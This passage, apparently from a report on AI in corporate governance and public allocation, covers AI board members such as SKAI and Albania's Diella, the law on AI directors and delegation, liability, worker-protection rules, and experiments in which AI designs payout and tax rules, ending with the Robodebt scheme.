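| SKAI, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan (2025) | Director with a vote | Gives an opinion and votes on each item | A majority of the board |
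| Diella, Albanian government (2025) | Minister | Would help prepare tenders and check documents | Procurement experts and the prime minister |

VITAL was never legally a director, and the board treated it as an observer. But according to the firm's managing partner, the board members agreed not to invest unless VITAL's analysis supported it. That is close to a veto, and it may have given VITAL more power than any other system in the table. The partner later credited VITAL with keeping the firm out of overhyped projects. Nobody outside the firm appears to have checked this.

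Mika is a humanoid robot that gives interviews, but Dictador's human executives have said that they make the major decisions. Aiden Insight has the most accurate title of the six, because it is called an observer and, like a human observer, has no vote. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) describes how Aiden Insight follows meetings as they happen, identifies the main themes and offers data and proposals.

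NetDragon's share price does not prove that Tang Yu, its AI chief executive, succeeded. Tang Yu is the usual example of success because the shares beat the Hong Kong market in the months after the appointment. But if a company's shares typically end up 20 percentage points above or below the market over six months, about three companies in ten would beat it by at least 10 points through luck alone. NetDragon also sells games and educational technology, so a popular game or a large order could have moved the price. Even a jump on the day of the announcement might only show that investors expected the publicity to help. To credit Tang Yu, an investor would need to know which decisions it made and what the human managers would have done instead, and NetDragon has not published such a record.

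### SKAI's vote in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, a state fund, owns much of Kazakhstan's energy and transport industry. The government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board in September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) quotes the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, calling this a "quantum leap", and also promises greater transparency.

At its first meeting, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 percent in a year, to 721 billion tenge. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) adds that the fund had signed 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers the year before. The 414 figure is probably a mistake, since it would mean fewer contracts than producers. It is unclear whether SKAI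 made the mistake or it was introduced in the written account. Reporting these figures did not require a seat on the board, since the fund's finance department could have supplied them.

SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election and the end of 2025. In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation said that SKAI and the other members had voted in favour on practically every question, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). The board decides by simple majority, so one vote matters only when the others are almost evenly split. If the other members agreed, the board would have reached the same decisions without SKAI.

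Most proposals that reach a board deserve to pass, so agreement does not show that SKAI's judgement is poor. But the fund gave SKAI the board's documents from 2008 onward, and a system that learns from a board's past decisions may just learn to approve. To find out, the fund could put a few proposals with planted flaws, such as an inflated valuation, on a test agenda and see whether SKAI votes against them.

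SKAI's independence is also doubtful. The government owns the fund, the prime minister chairs its board, and Kazakhstan's AI ministry owns the language model on which SKAI runs. An independent director is supposed to be able to resist the dominant shareholder, but here the shareholder controls the model the director runs on. Ospanov reports that the fund told the stock exchange SKAI was an independent director, but Samruk-Kazyna's later *Board of Directors* counts SKAI among eight members and not among the four independent ones. The fund's *Board of Directors and its Committees* does not list SKAI on the audit committee or the committee that deals with executives' pay, and it describes the fund's use of AI as preparing recommendations to support decisions, which is an adviser's role.

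### Is SKAI's seat lawful?

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, as published in the legal database Adilet, allows only individuals to be directors and forbids them to hand their functions to anyone else. The fund relies on a special law under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the firm Unicase, argues that this special law covers who elects the directors, not who is eligible. He also asks who fills in SKAI's ballot when the board votes in writing, as it did at 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025. If an employee signs for SKAI, that might count as handing over a director's functions, which the joint-stock company law forbids.

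The financial regulator agrees that SKAI cannot be a director. It told QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, that the rule covers every joint-stock company, including those the state owns, and that an independent director must have professional judgement and be personally liable. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported the reply in January 2026. QAMS had also asked the prosecutor general for an opinion, warning that courts might cancel decisions in which SKAI took part, according to Profit.kz's *К «Самрук-Казына» возникли вопросы из-за ИИ в составе правления*. Samruk-Kazyna's web page *Board of Directors* still listed SKAI as a director in late August 2026.

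Ospanov advises investors to obtain written promises of compensation in case a court strikes down a deal. The risk is probably small for now. Under the law he cites, only a shareholder or a director who voted against the decision or missed the meeting can challenge it, and the fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. But a director in conflict with the rest of the board might use a technicality to try to overturn a vote.

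In November 2026, Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained Zhakupov and the head of the national railway on suspicion of corruption, according to Trend's *Kazakhstan detains heads of Samruk-Kazyna and KTZ over corruption suspicions* (2026). A court later approved their arrest, and the service alleges that the fund's former leadership organised a corrupt scheme, according to Interfax's *Член правления "Казатомпрома" задержан по подозрению в коррупции* (2026). Neither report connects these allegations with SKAI. If the allegations prove true, they will illustrate a limit on what any AI director can do for transparency, because SKAI works from the documents it receives, and people who take bribes leave them out of those documents.

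### Albania's minister for tenders

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI bot, as a minister that would manage and award every public tender, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025). He said tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to the German broadcaster DW.

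Diella's legal position is much weaker than this suggests. DW reports that the president's decree approving the new cabinet did not list Diella as a minister and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, concludes that Diella was not really part of the government. A week after Rama's announcement, Diella's avatar told parliament that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Fortune (2025).

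Its planned work is also more modest. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes four tasks: helping to draft the terms of a tender, setting the conditions that bidders must meet, fixing price limits, and checking that the documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations.

These tasks could still matter a great deal, because officials can rig a tender before anyone bids. For example, a city that wants 20 buses could accept bids only from companies that have delivered 20 buses in Albania in the past two years. If only one company has done so, it can charge almost what it likes, and even an honest evaluator will select it. Diella could help by flagging such conditions. But if an official can tell Diella to include them, the conditions will look more respectable because a machine wrote them.

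Kayser-Bril fears that the software will allow corruption on a new scale. This is plausible, since a dishonest official usually controls only a few tenders, while someone who controls Diella's instructions could influence all of them. But software can keep a complete record of its instructions, which a corrupt official would not do. Much depends on whether outsiders can read that record. In *AI in public Procurement*, Brojka (2026) calls on governments to provide a legal framework for responsible use of AI. Albania could also publish the number of bidders and the winning prices before and after Diella's introduction. These figures do not appear to be available yet, so there is no evidence that Diella has reduced or increased corruption.

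### AI in shareholder voting

AI may already have more influence over companies through shareholder votes than through seats on boards. A large fund manager might own shares in 3,000 companies, each of which asks its shareholders to vote on ten items a year. At half an hour per item, voting would take 15,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about eight people. Many fund managers therefore pay proxy advisers, firms that study company meetings and recommend how to vote. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, dominate the American market.

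In 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business began using an in-house AI system in place of proxy advisers for its American shareholder votes. The system analyses information about company meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers, who can reject them. With thousands of votes to cast in a few weeks, how often managers reject the recommendations would be a better measure of the system's power than its formal role as an adviser.

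The change could reduce the risk of shared errors, since fewer investors would follow the same two advisers, unless their systems all relied on the same language model. But JPMorgan sells services to many of the companies whose directors its funds elect, so Enriques and Zetzsche's question about who configures the software applies to shareholders as well as boards.

### Who may be a director

Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. German law requires the same of everyone on a stock corporation's two boards, the management board that runs the company and the supervisory board that appoints and oversees it. British law requires a company to have at least one human director but lets other companies fill the remaining seats. Software cannot take one of those seats in its own name, because it is neither a human nor a company.

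A chief executive does not have to be a director. Delaware lets each corporation set its officers' titles and duties in its bylaws or by board decision, and the statute does not expressly require officers to be human. But federal law requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed American company to certify its financial reports personally, and a person who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A listed company run by an AI would still need a person to sign, and that person might be responsible for accounts that depend on decisions they neither made nor fully understand.

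### How far a board may delegate

A Delaware corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so the directors can leave prices, purchasing and most hiring to others, including an AI. But the board must make some decisions itself, such as approving a merger before shareholders vote on it. In Germany, the management board must lead the company on its own responsibility. Lawyers generally take this to mean that an AI may prepare and carry out decisions but cannot take over the core of leadership. British directors must exercise independent judgement, and one who always followed an AI's recommendations would probably breach that duty.

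Delegating a task does not end the duty to supervise it. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 after a trader in Singapore, Nick Leeson, lost £827 million. He was in charge of both the trading and the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide his losses. A British court later disqualified several senior managers from serving as directors because they had failed to supervise him properly. A board would repeat the bank's mistake if it let an AI both run a division and write the reports on it.

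Directors can also be careless when they approve a decision. In 1985, Delaware's supreme court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, at which they relied mainly on a 20-minute oral presentation. They had not seen the merger agreement or asked how the price was set. Directors who approve an AI's forty-page plan after reading only the summary could face the same criticism, even if the plan is excellent.

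Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from outside experts chosen with care by the company. Because the statute refers to persons, it is unclear whether the protection covers reliance on an AI's analysis. A cautious board would ask a human officer to check the analysis and present it as her own report. The directors would then have a person to rely on, but the company would benefit only if she actually checked the analysis.

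### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Suppose the AI in the earlier plant-closure example dismisses 400 workers without the notice the law requires, and the company owes each of them two months' pay at $4,000 a month. The company has to pay the full $3.2 million and cannot avoid this by blaming the software. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024.

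Shareholders might then sue the directors to recover the $3.2 million for the company. In Delaware, they would have to show at least gross negligence. Most large companies' charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness, so in practice the shareholders would need to prove disloyalty or bad faith, for example that the directors knew the AI was ignoring employment law and did nothing. German law is tougher on managers, who must prove they took proper care if the company sues them. The company could also sue the AI's developer, but software contracts commonly cap the developer's liability.

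In Delaware, therefore, the shareholders would probably bear most of the loss. The same would be true if a human manager had made the mistake, since few managers have $3.2 million. But the company could dismiss the manager, and she would have trouble finding another job. The AI has no savings or career to lose, so the law can influence its conduct only through the people who choose, instruct and supervise it. If the law protects those people from nearly every claim, they have little reason to supervise the AI closely.

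### A company with no people in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law might already allow software to do without human directors. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible kind of company whose owners are called members. The members can write most of its rules themselves in an operating agreement. His method has four steps:

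1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers money to the LLC and puts the program in control of it.
4. She resigns, which leaves an LLC with no members and an agreement that still binds it.

An LLC is a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and go to court. The program would not become a legal person itself, but controlling one would be just as useful for most business purposes. Such an LLC might even sit on a British board beside a human director.

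LLC laws commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time, often 90 days, so Bayern's argument depends on finding a state where the operating agreement can override this rule. A founder could also try to avoid the rule by having two LLCs own each other, but a court might regard that as a sham. More generally, judges could reason that legislators gave members so much freedom because they expected companies to have members. The company would also have trouble opening a bank account, since American banks generally have to identify a human who controls the company first.

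Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agreed with Bayern about the law and found it alarming. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, because no one behind them could be punished. Victims could sue such a company, but once its money was gone there would be no owner to pursue. That seems a good reason for legislators to close the gap rather than wait for a court to decide whether it exists.

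Bayern's method has little appeal for an ordinary company because it works only by removing the owners, and investors want to own shares and be able to replace whoever runs the firm. A company that wants an AI in charge can get nearly the same result with a human board that rarely interferes.

### Automated decisions about workers

A company can lawfully let an AI choose its suppliers, but European law restricts what the AI may decide about staff. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as dismissal clearly does. Exceptions apply, for example, when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand human intervention, give their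 own view and contest the decision.

Courts have made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a manager click "approve". In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an AI that only rates employees may be making the decision to dismiss them if managers nearly always dismiss those with the lowest ratings.

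Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or end the account or contract of someone who works through an app, such as a driver or courier. The platform has to give its reasons in writing, and the worker can ask for a review. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. It does not protect a shop assistant whose employer uses an AI manager, because she does not work through a platform.

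The EU's AI Act also covers ordinary employers, and classes AI systems as high-risk if companies use them to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor workers, or to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. Employers will have to tell workers that they are subject to such a system, keep its records and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. Until then, most European employees will have to rely on the GDPR and national employment law.

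In September 2026, California banned dismissals decided by AI alone, a month after Luna recommended dismissing an employee at Andon Market. The ban might have made no difference there, because humans prompted the recommendation and carried it out. An employee in that case would gain more from a right to see the record, including what the humans had asked the AI, and to challenge the decision before someone who could reverse it.

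## Experiments in which AI divides money

Laws on automated decisions let people object to an AI's decisions, but they do not specify how an AI should divide money. Researchers have studied this using games played for small sums, simulated economies, and language models asked to share out goods. In one game, players preferred an AI's way of sharing a fund to the way human referees shared it, though a simple formula was almost as popular.

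### A game about sharing a fund

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI to find a way of sharing money that a majority would vote for. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In their game, four people play ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The software multiplies the fund by 1.6, and a referee divides the result.

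The referee could follow one of three familiar rules:

- Equal shares. Everyone gets a quarter of the enlarged fund, whatever they put in.
- Shares by amount. Everyone gets back 1.6 coins for each coin they put in.
- Shares by fraction. Payouts are proportional to the fraction of their own coins that players put in, so 2 coins out of 2 count as much as 10 out of 10.

Each of these rules had a weakness when people played under it. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each extra coin contributed, so contributions fell over the rounds. Sharing by amount encouraged people to contribute but left the rich player far ahead. Sharing by fraction helped the poorer players, who quickly learned to contribute, but gave the rich player little reason to do so. For example, if she has 10 coins, the others have 4 each, and everyone contributes everything, the fund grows to 35.2 coins and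 each player gets 8.8, which is less than the 10 she could have kept.

### How the AI found its rule

Training an AI on live players would have been slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues first built virtual players. They trained neural networks on records of about 4,000 earlier players to predict how much a person would contribute next.

The virtual players also had to vote. Pilot games had shown that people tend to prefer the rule that pays them more relative to the coins they start with. For each player, let d be the total of payout divided by starting coins over ten rounds under rule A, minus the same total under rule B. The virtual player votes for A with probability

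1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)).

A player who does equally well under both rules has a 50 percent chance of choosing A. If a player with 4 coins a round gets 2 more coins over the whole game under A, d is 0.5 and the chance rises to 67 percent.

The AI then adjusted its own rule to win more of these votes. It competed against the rule of sharing by fraction, which had won simulated elections against the other hand-written rules. Training took about ten million simulated games, half under each rule.

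The result was a neural network that pays player i

1.6C × exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)).

C is the total that the players put in, and s is a score that the network calculates for each player from everyone's coins and contributions in that round. The exponentials make every share positive and ensure that the shares add up to one. No short formula gives the scores, but the researchers could map what the network does because it has no memory of earlier rounds. It mostly divides the money according to the fraction of their coins that players put in, but pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half.

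Suppose Rosa has 10 coins and puts in 6, while Tim, Uma and Vic have 4 each and put in 4, 3 and 1. The 14 coins they put in grow to 22.4.

| Player | Puts in | Equal shares | By amount | By fraction | Rough version of the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 6 of 10 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Tim | 4 of 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Uma | 3 of 4 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Vic | 1 of 4 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0 |

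The last column uses a rough version of the AI's rule, in which anyone who puts in less than half of their coins gets nothing and the others split the pot in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in. The network's own payouts would differ somewhat. Vic also keeps the three coins he did not put in, so under equal shares he ends the round with 8.6 coins, while Tim, who put in everything, has 5.6. Under the rough version of the AI's rule, Vic ends with 3 coins and Tim with 9.5.

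### How people voted

New players then tried the rules for real money, earning up to £8 each. They played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and then voted. The votes set the chance that each rule would govern a final four rounds, so players had a reason to vote for the one they preferred. They knew the rules only as referees A and B, so the experiment did not test whether people would knowingly choose an AI.

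| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Shares by amount | 60.8% |
| Shares by fraction | 54.5% |
| An AI trained with perfectly rational virtual players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The narrow win over sharing by fraction depended on how unequal the players were. In a draft of the study by Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, the AI's rule won 64.5 percent of the votes when every player had 10 coins, but only 43.5 percent when the three poorer players had 2. The published article combines the two most unequal versions of the game, in which the AI's rule got 47.4 percent, and reports no reliable difference. Its test was one-sided, so it could detect a win for the AI but not a loss.

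The human referees were 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. They refereed the version in which the poorer players had 4 coins. Compared with the AI, they paid less to poor players who contributed generously and were less willing to give the rich player a low payout.

The human referees had only three practice games and a short refresher, while the AI had trained on millions of simulated games. Sharing by fraction also won 48.2 percent of the votes against the AI in this version of the game, so a referee who simply applied that formula would probably have been about as popular as the AI. As with the fixed strategy in CEO-Bench, a good rule written by people competed better with the AI than people's improvised decisions did.

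### Majority approval as a goal

Koster and colleagues chose votes as the goal so that AI researchers would not have to impose their own idea of fairness. But the votes mostly measured self-interest. In the draft's questionnaire, the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee the player expected to benefit from more.

The voting formula also gives the AI little reason to avoid taking more from a player who is already likely to vote against it. Suppose a player starts each round with 10 coins and would finish the game with 20 fewer coins under the AI's rule than under the rival rule. Her chance of voting for the AI's rule is about 6 percent, and taking another 20 coins from her lowers it only to 0.4 percent. Giving two of those coins to a player who starts each round with 4 coins and has a 50 percent chance of voting for the AI's rule raises his chance to 67 percent.

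In this game, the rich player could protect herself by keeping her coins. The AI trained with perfectly rational virtual players learned to pay mostly the three poorer players. When real people played under its rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people too ill to work, would not have this protection. The game could not test for this danger, because whenever the players were unequal, the minority was a single rich player.

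Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority". They suggest adding minority protections to the AI's goal, much as the law often protects minorities from elected governments. Somebody would have to choose those protections, which brings back some of the judgement the vote was supposed to replace. They also say their results do not support "AI government", and that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt any rule an AI designs.

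Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe a later method that needs no hand-written rivals for training, which leaves less room for the researchers' own views about fairness. The AI starts with a random rule, improves it over about seven cycles of votes by new players, and then beats strong rules that people devised. The review adds that even a well-designed vote leaves out much of democracy, including debate that may change people's minds.

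### Keeping a shared pool alive

An AI can also try to increase the group's total gain instead of winning the group's votes. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a game in which four players share a pool that they can exhaust, like a fishery. The pool starts at 200 units, the most it can hold. Each round, the AI hands out some of it, and the players decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40 percent.

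If each player receives 50 units and returns 36, the 144 units grow to just over 200, which refills the pool, and each player has gained 14. If one player keeps all 50, the pool refills only to 151, and everyone may get less next time.

The researchers compared the AI with equal allocation, allocation in proportion to what each player had just returned, and a half-and-half mixture of the two. Forty groups of real people played under each rule.

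| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixture | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| AI | 65% | About 36% |

Equal allocation let players live off what others returned until the pool was empty. Proportional allocation created a poverty trap, because a player who returned nothing got nothing in the next round and so had nothing to return. The AI also stopped giving money to some players, but usually for only a few rounds, and it adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool.

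Under the AI's allocation, the players' total gain was about two and a half times as large as under proportional allocation, the best of the three simple rules. The gains were also shared more equally, although nobody had trained the AI to promote equality. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything, was just over 0.2 under the AI and just under 0.4 under proportional allocation.

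The researchers then studied the AI's choices and wrote a simpler rule that people could understand. This rule kept the pool going as well as the AI did, and players liked it more. This may be the most useful result of these experiments, because an organisation could adopt a rule that an AI discovered without leaving the AI in charge. People could examine the rule before voting for it, and someone could apply it with a calculator.

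### The AI Economist

Governments can rarely experiment with a whole tax system, so researchers have simulated the taxpayers as well. *The AI Economist* (2021), by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, simulates a small economy in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The workers differ in how much they earn from building, so the skilled ones become builders while the others gather materials and sell them. Each worker is a neural network that learns to earn as much after tax as it can with as little labour as possible.

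A second AI, the planner, sets the tax rate for each income band at the start of each of ten simulated years. The software returns the revenue to the workers in equal shares. The planner can observe trades but not the workers' skill. Training can easily become unstable because the workers and the planner adapt to each other. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the workers practise under random taxes before the planner began to learn.

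The planner's main objective was productivity multiplied by equality. Suppose the economy produces 1,000 coins without taxes and scores 0.5 for equality, for a product of 500. If a tax cuts output to 900 but raises equality to 0.6, the product rises to 540 and the planner would choose the tax. It would reject the same tax if output fell to 800, because the product would be 480. Multiplying the two is one choice of social welfare function, and another would set a different limit on how much output the planner gives up for equality.

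Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It gives the best tax rate on an extra dollar of income as

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

G is how much society values an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The number a describes how incomes are spread around that level. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when they can keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. If G is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.87, the best rate is about 31 percent. If people respond more strongly and e is 3, the best rate falls to about 12 percent.

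In a simple economy where each worker decides only once how much to work, the planner learned tax rates nearly identical to the formula's. In the building economy, its taxes scored about 12 percent higher on productivity times equality with four workers, and 8.6 percent higher with ten. When the goal was instead a weighted average of the workers' well-being, the gains were about 8 percent with four workers and about 2 percent with ten.

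The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder made her buy less wood and stone. Their prices fell, and the poorest workers earned less even though the tax did not apply to them. A standard estimate of the elasticity, based on the workers' incomes and taxes, was 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of around 3. Zheng and colleagues used that best value in the comparison, so a poor estimate does not explain why the planner did better.

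### Which results depend on the simulated workers

The 12 percent gain and the tax rates that the planner chose depend on the details of the simulated wood-and-stone economy, but the finding that a tax formula can fail when people trade with each other does not. With four workers, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes and much lower rates just above and just below them. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include one of the AI Economist's designers, criticise the original study for producing rates above 50 percent at every income level and up to 80 percent on low incomes. They doubt that such a plan would be politically acceptable.

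High earners in the simulation learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to another so that more of it fell into bands with low rates. But the simulated workers could not emigrate, hide income, retire or vote for a different planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the ranking of the tax systems depends on the chosen social welfare function and on people responding only in the ways the model includes. Zheng and colleagues say that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each new tax, but this is true only for the kinds of adaptation that the designers included.

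In the sharing game, the AI trained with perfectly rational players lost to the one trained with imitations of real people, although the two did about equally well when everyone started with 10 coins. A planner trained only with rational workers might likewise choose taxes that work worse on real ones, especially in an unequal society.

Zheng and colleagues say that their results are not ready for use in real policy. They also warn that someone could manipulate a larger version to increase inequality and then avoid responsibility by citing the AI's recommendation. A later paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), uses the AI Economist to weigh deaths against unemployment during the Covid-19 pandemic. It also explicitly warns against using its results to make actual policy.

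### Language models as taxpayers

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, tried to make the taxpayers more lifelike by having a language model play them. Their economy had 100 workers, all run by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, with skills and backgrounds drawn from American census data. Each worker also had a personality. One was an entrepreneur who worked more than 60 hours a week and saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. The same model acted as the planner, which proposed changes to tax rates based on the results of earlier ones.

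The planner reached about 90 percent of the best achievable welfare once the tax years were long enough for the workers to adjust. The wording of its instructions made a large difference. In one version, removing a single sentence, an instruction to keep successful tax rates, cut the result from 85 percent to 63 percent.

It is less clear whether the planner beat the Saez formula. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that the planner produced higher welfare than the formula, but in their introduction they claim only similar welfare. Their version of the formula was also a weaker baseline than the one in the AI Economist, because they calculated its rates only once, at the start, from an estimated elasticity. Zheng and colleagues had found that this kind of estimate was far too low.

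Giving simulated workers opinions does not necessarily make them more realistic than workers who just gather wood. In one version of the simulation, workers who disliked the tax system lost a fixed amount of well-being, and a mismatch of one tax bracket was enough to halve their well-being. The planner therefore learned to please workers whose anger was set by a number in the program. Researchers could check the workers' realism by simulating a past tax change and comparing their working hours with those of real people.

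### Asking language models to divide goods

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested how models divide resources when asked for the fairest division without first being trained for the task. A manager would use a chatbot the same way to divide bonuses or office equipment. Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro problems from a 2007 experiment with people, and posed each problem to each model 100 times.

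One of their examples shows how the definition of fairness affects the answer. Two people want a lamp, a clock and a radio (the item names are invented). The first person values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

| First person gets | Second person gets | Value to each | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Clock | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share |
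| Radio | Lamp | 35 and 35 | Both do equally well |
| Lamp | Clock and radio | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Lamp and radio | Clock | 80 and 40 | The total is as high as possible |

In the original experiment, people often chose the division that left everyone as equal as possible. The models rarely chose that division unless it was also envy-free, meaning nobody preferred another person's share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave envy-free answers 51.1 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent for people. It often gave each person their favourite item and threw the rest away. GPT-4o came closest to people's choices on most problems.

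Some problems also included money, which can even out a division. If there were 20 dollars to share in the example, giving all of it to the first person in the third row would bring both people to 65. GPT-4o used money this way, but the other three generally did not.

The models' answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of divisions instead of producing their own, they consistently picked the most equal one. This suggests that they had trouble finding equal divisions rather than being biased against them. Without an instruction to be fair, the models tended to maximise the total. When the researchers told a model to prioritise a particular kind of fairness, it often failed to do so. All four models also changed their answers when they were among the recipients, while people's answers showed no reliable change.

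Newer models are much better at arithmetic, so they may find equal divisions more easily than these models from 2024. But disagreement with people is not always a mistake. A model that gives two people 45 and 65 instead of 35 each departs from the human preference for equality, but makes both people better off.

For a company, the model's sensitivity to wording may be a bigger problem than the choice of rule. If one manager asks for a fair division of bonuses and another asks for a good one, their staff could receive different amounts even though neither manager meant to choose a different policy. The company could avoid this by choosing the rule itself and using the model only to calculate the amounts.

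### From small games to real budgets

These games leave out much of what makes a real budget difficult. Every payout is in coins, so nobody has to decide how many school places are worth one hip operation. A player risks a few pounds, cannot leave for another country and has no party or newspaper to campaign for a different rule. Support for a rule that players chose after ten rounds might also fade over ten years as people find ways around it.

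The games can also make an AI look more necessary than it is. Players in the shared-pool game could not talk, make agreements or punish each other, and earlier experiments found that people cooperate more when they can. Fishing communities have often managed their waters in these ways. If the players had been able to talk before each round, equal allocation might have lasted much longer and the AI's lead might have been smaller.

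The sharing game depends most of all on knowing how many coins each player has. Governments can see much of what people earn, but not how much they could have earned. In the earlier example, Rosa put in 6 of her 10 coins. If she could pretend to have only 6, she would appear to have given everything. Sharing by fraction would then pay her 7.5 coins instead of 5.2, and the rough version of the AI's rule would pay her 8.1 instead of 5.7. Under both rules she gains by hiding wealth, much as departments gain by exaggerating when a planner simply asks them what a machine is worth. The AI didn't face this problem because the software gave it the number of coins each player had.

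A profit-sharing scheme in a small firm is more like the game than a national budget is, because the size of the fund is known and the same people divide it every year. Staff could try an AI-designed rule for one year and a simple formula the next, then vote on which to keep. They would still have to agree how to measure contributions, and a colleague who quietly helps others might look like Vic.

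## Algorithms that already set benefits, aid and pay

Governments and large firms have used algorithms to allocate money for years, and some of these systems have a long public record. Most are far simpler than a language model, and one of the most damaging did little more than divide a person's income by a number of fortnights.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, a government scheme that became known as Robodebt looked for overpayments by comparing people's reported earnings with tax office records. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the scheme spread the income declared by the employer evenly over the period under review. It then claimed back any benefit the person would not have been entitled to on that average income, according to text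 from the official inquiry reposted by Self-Employed Australia.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Mia studies for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and earns nothing. She then stops claiming and takes a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

| Mia's 13 fortnights on benefits | Earnings per fortnight | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Overpayment |
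|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes | $1,000 | $75 | $500 | $425 |

The scheme would bill Mia for $5,525, although she reported all her income correctly. To overturn the debt, she would have to find old payslips and prove when she earned the money. Students were especially at risk because the academic and tax years do not coincide, as an expert who advised the inquiry explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

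The government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages roughly $4,000 each. Mamamia's *'Crude and cruel.' The Robodebt report has been released* reports that the government collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

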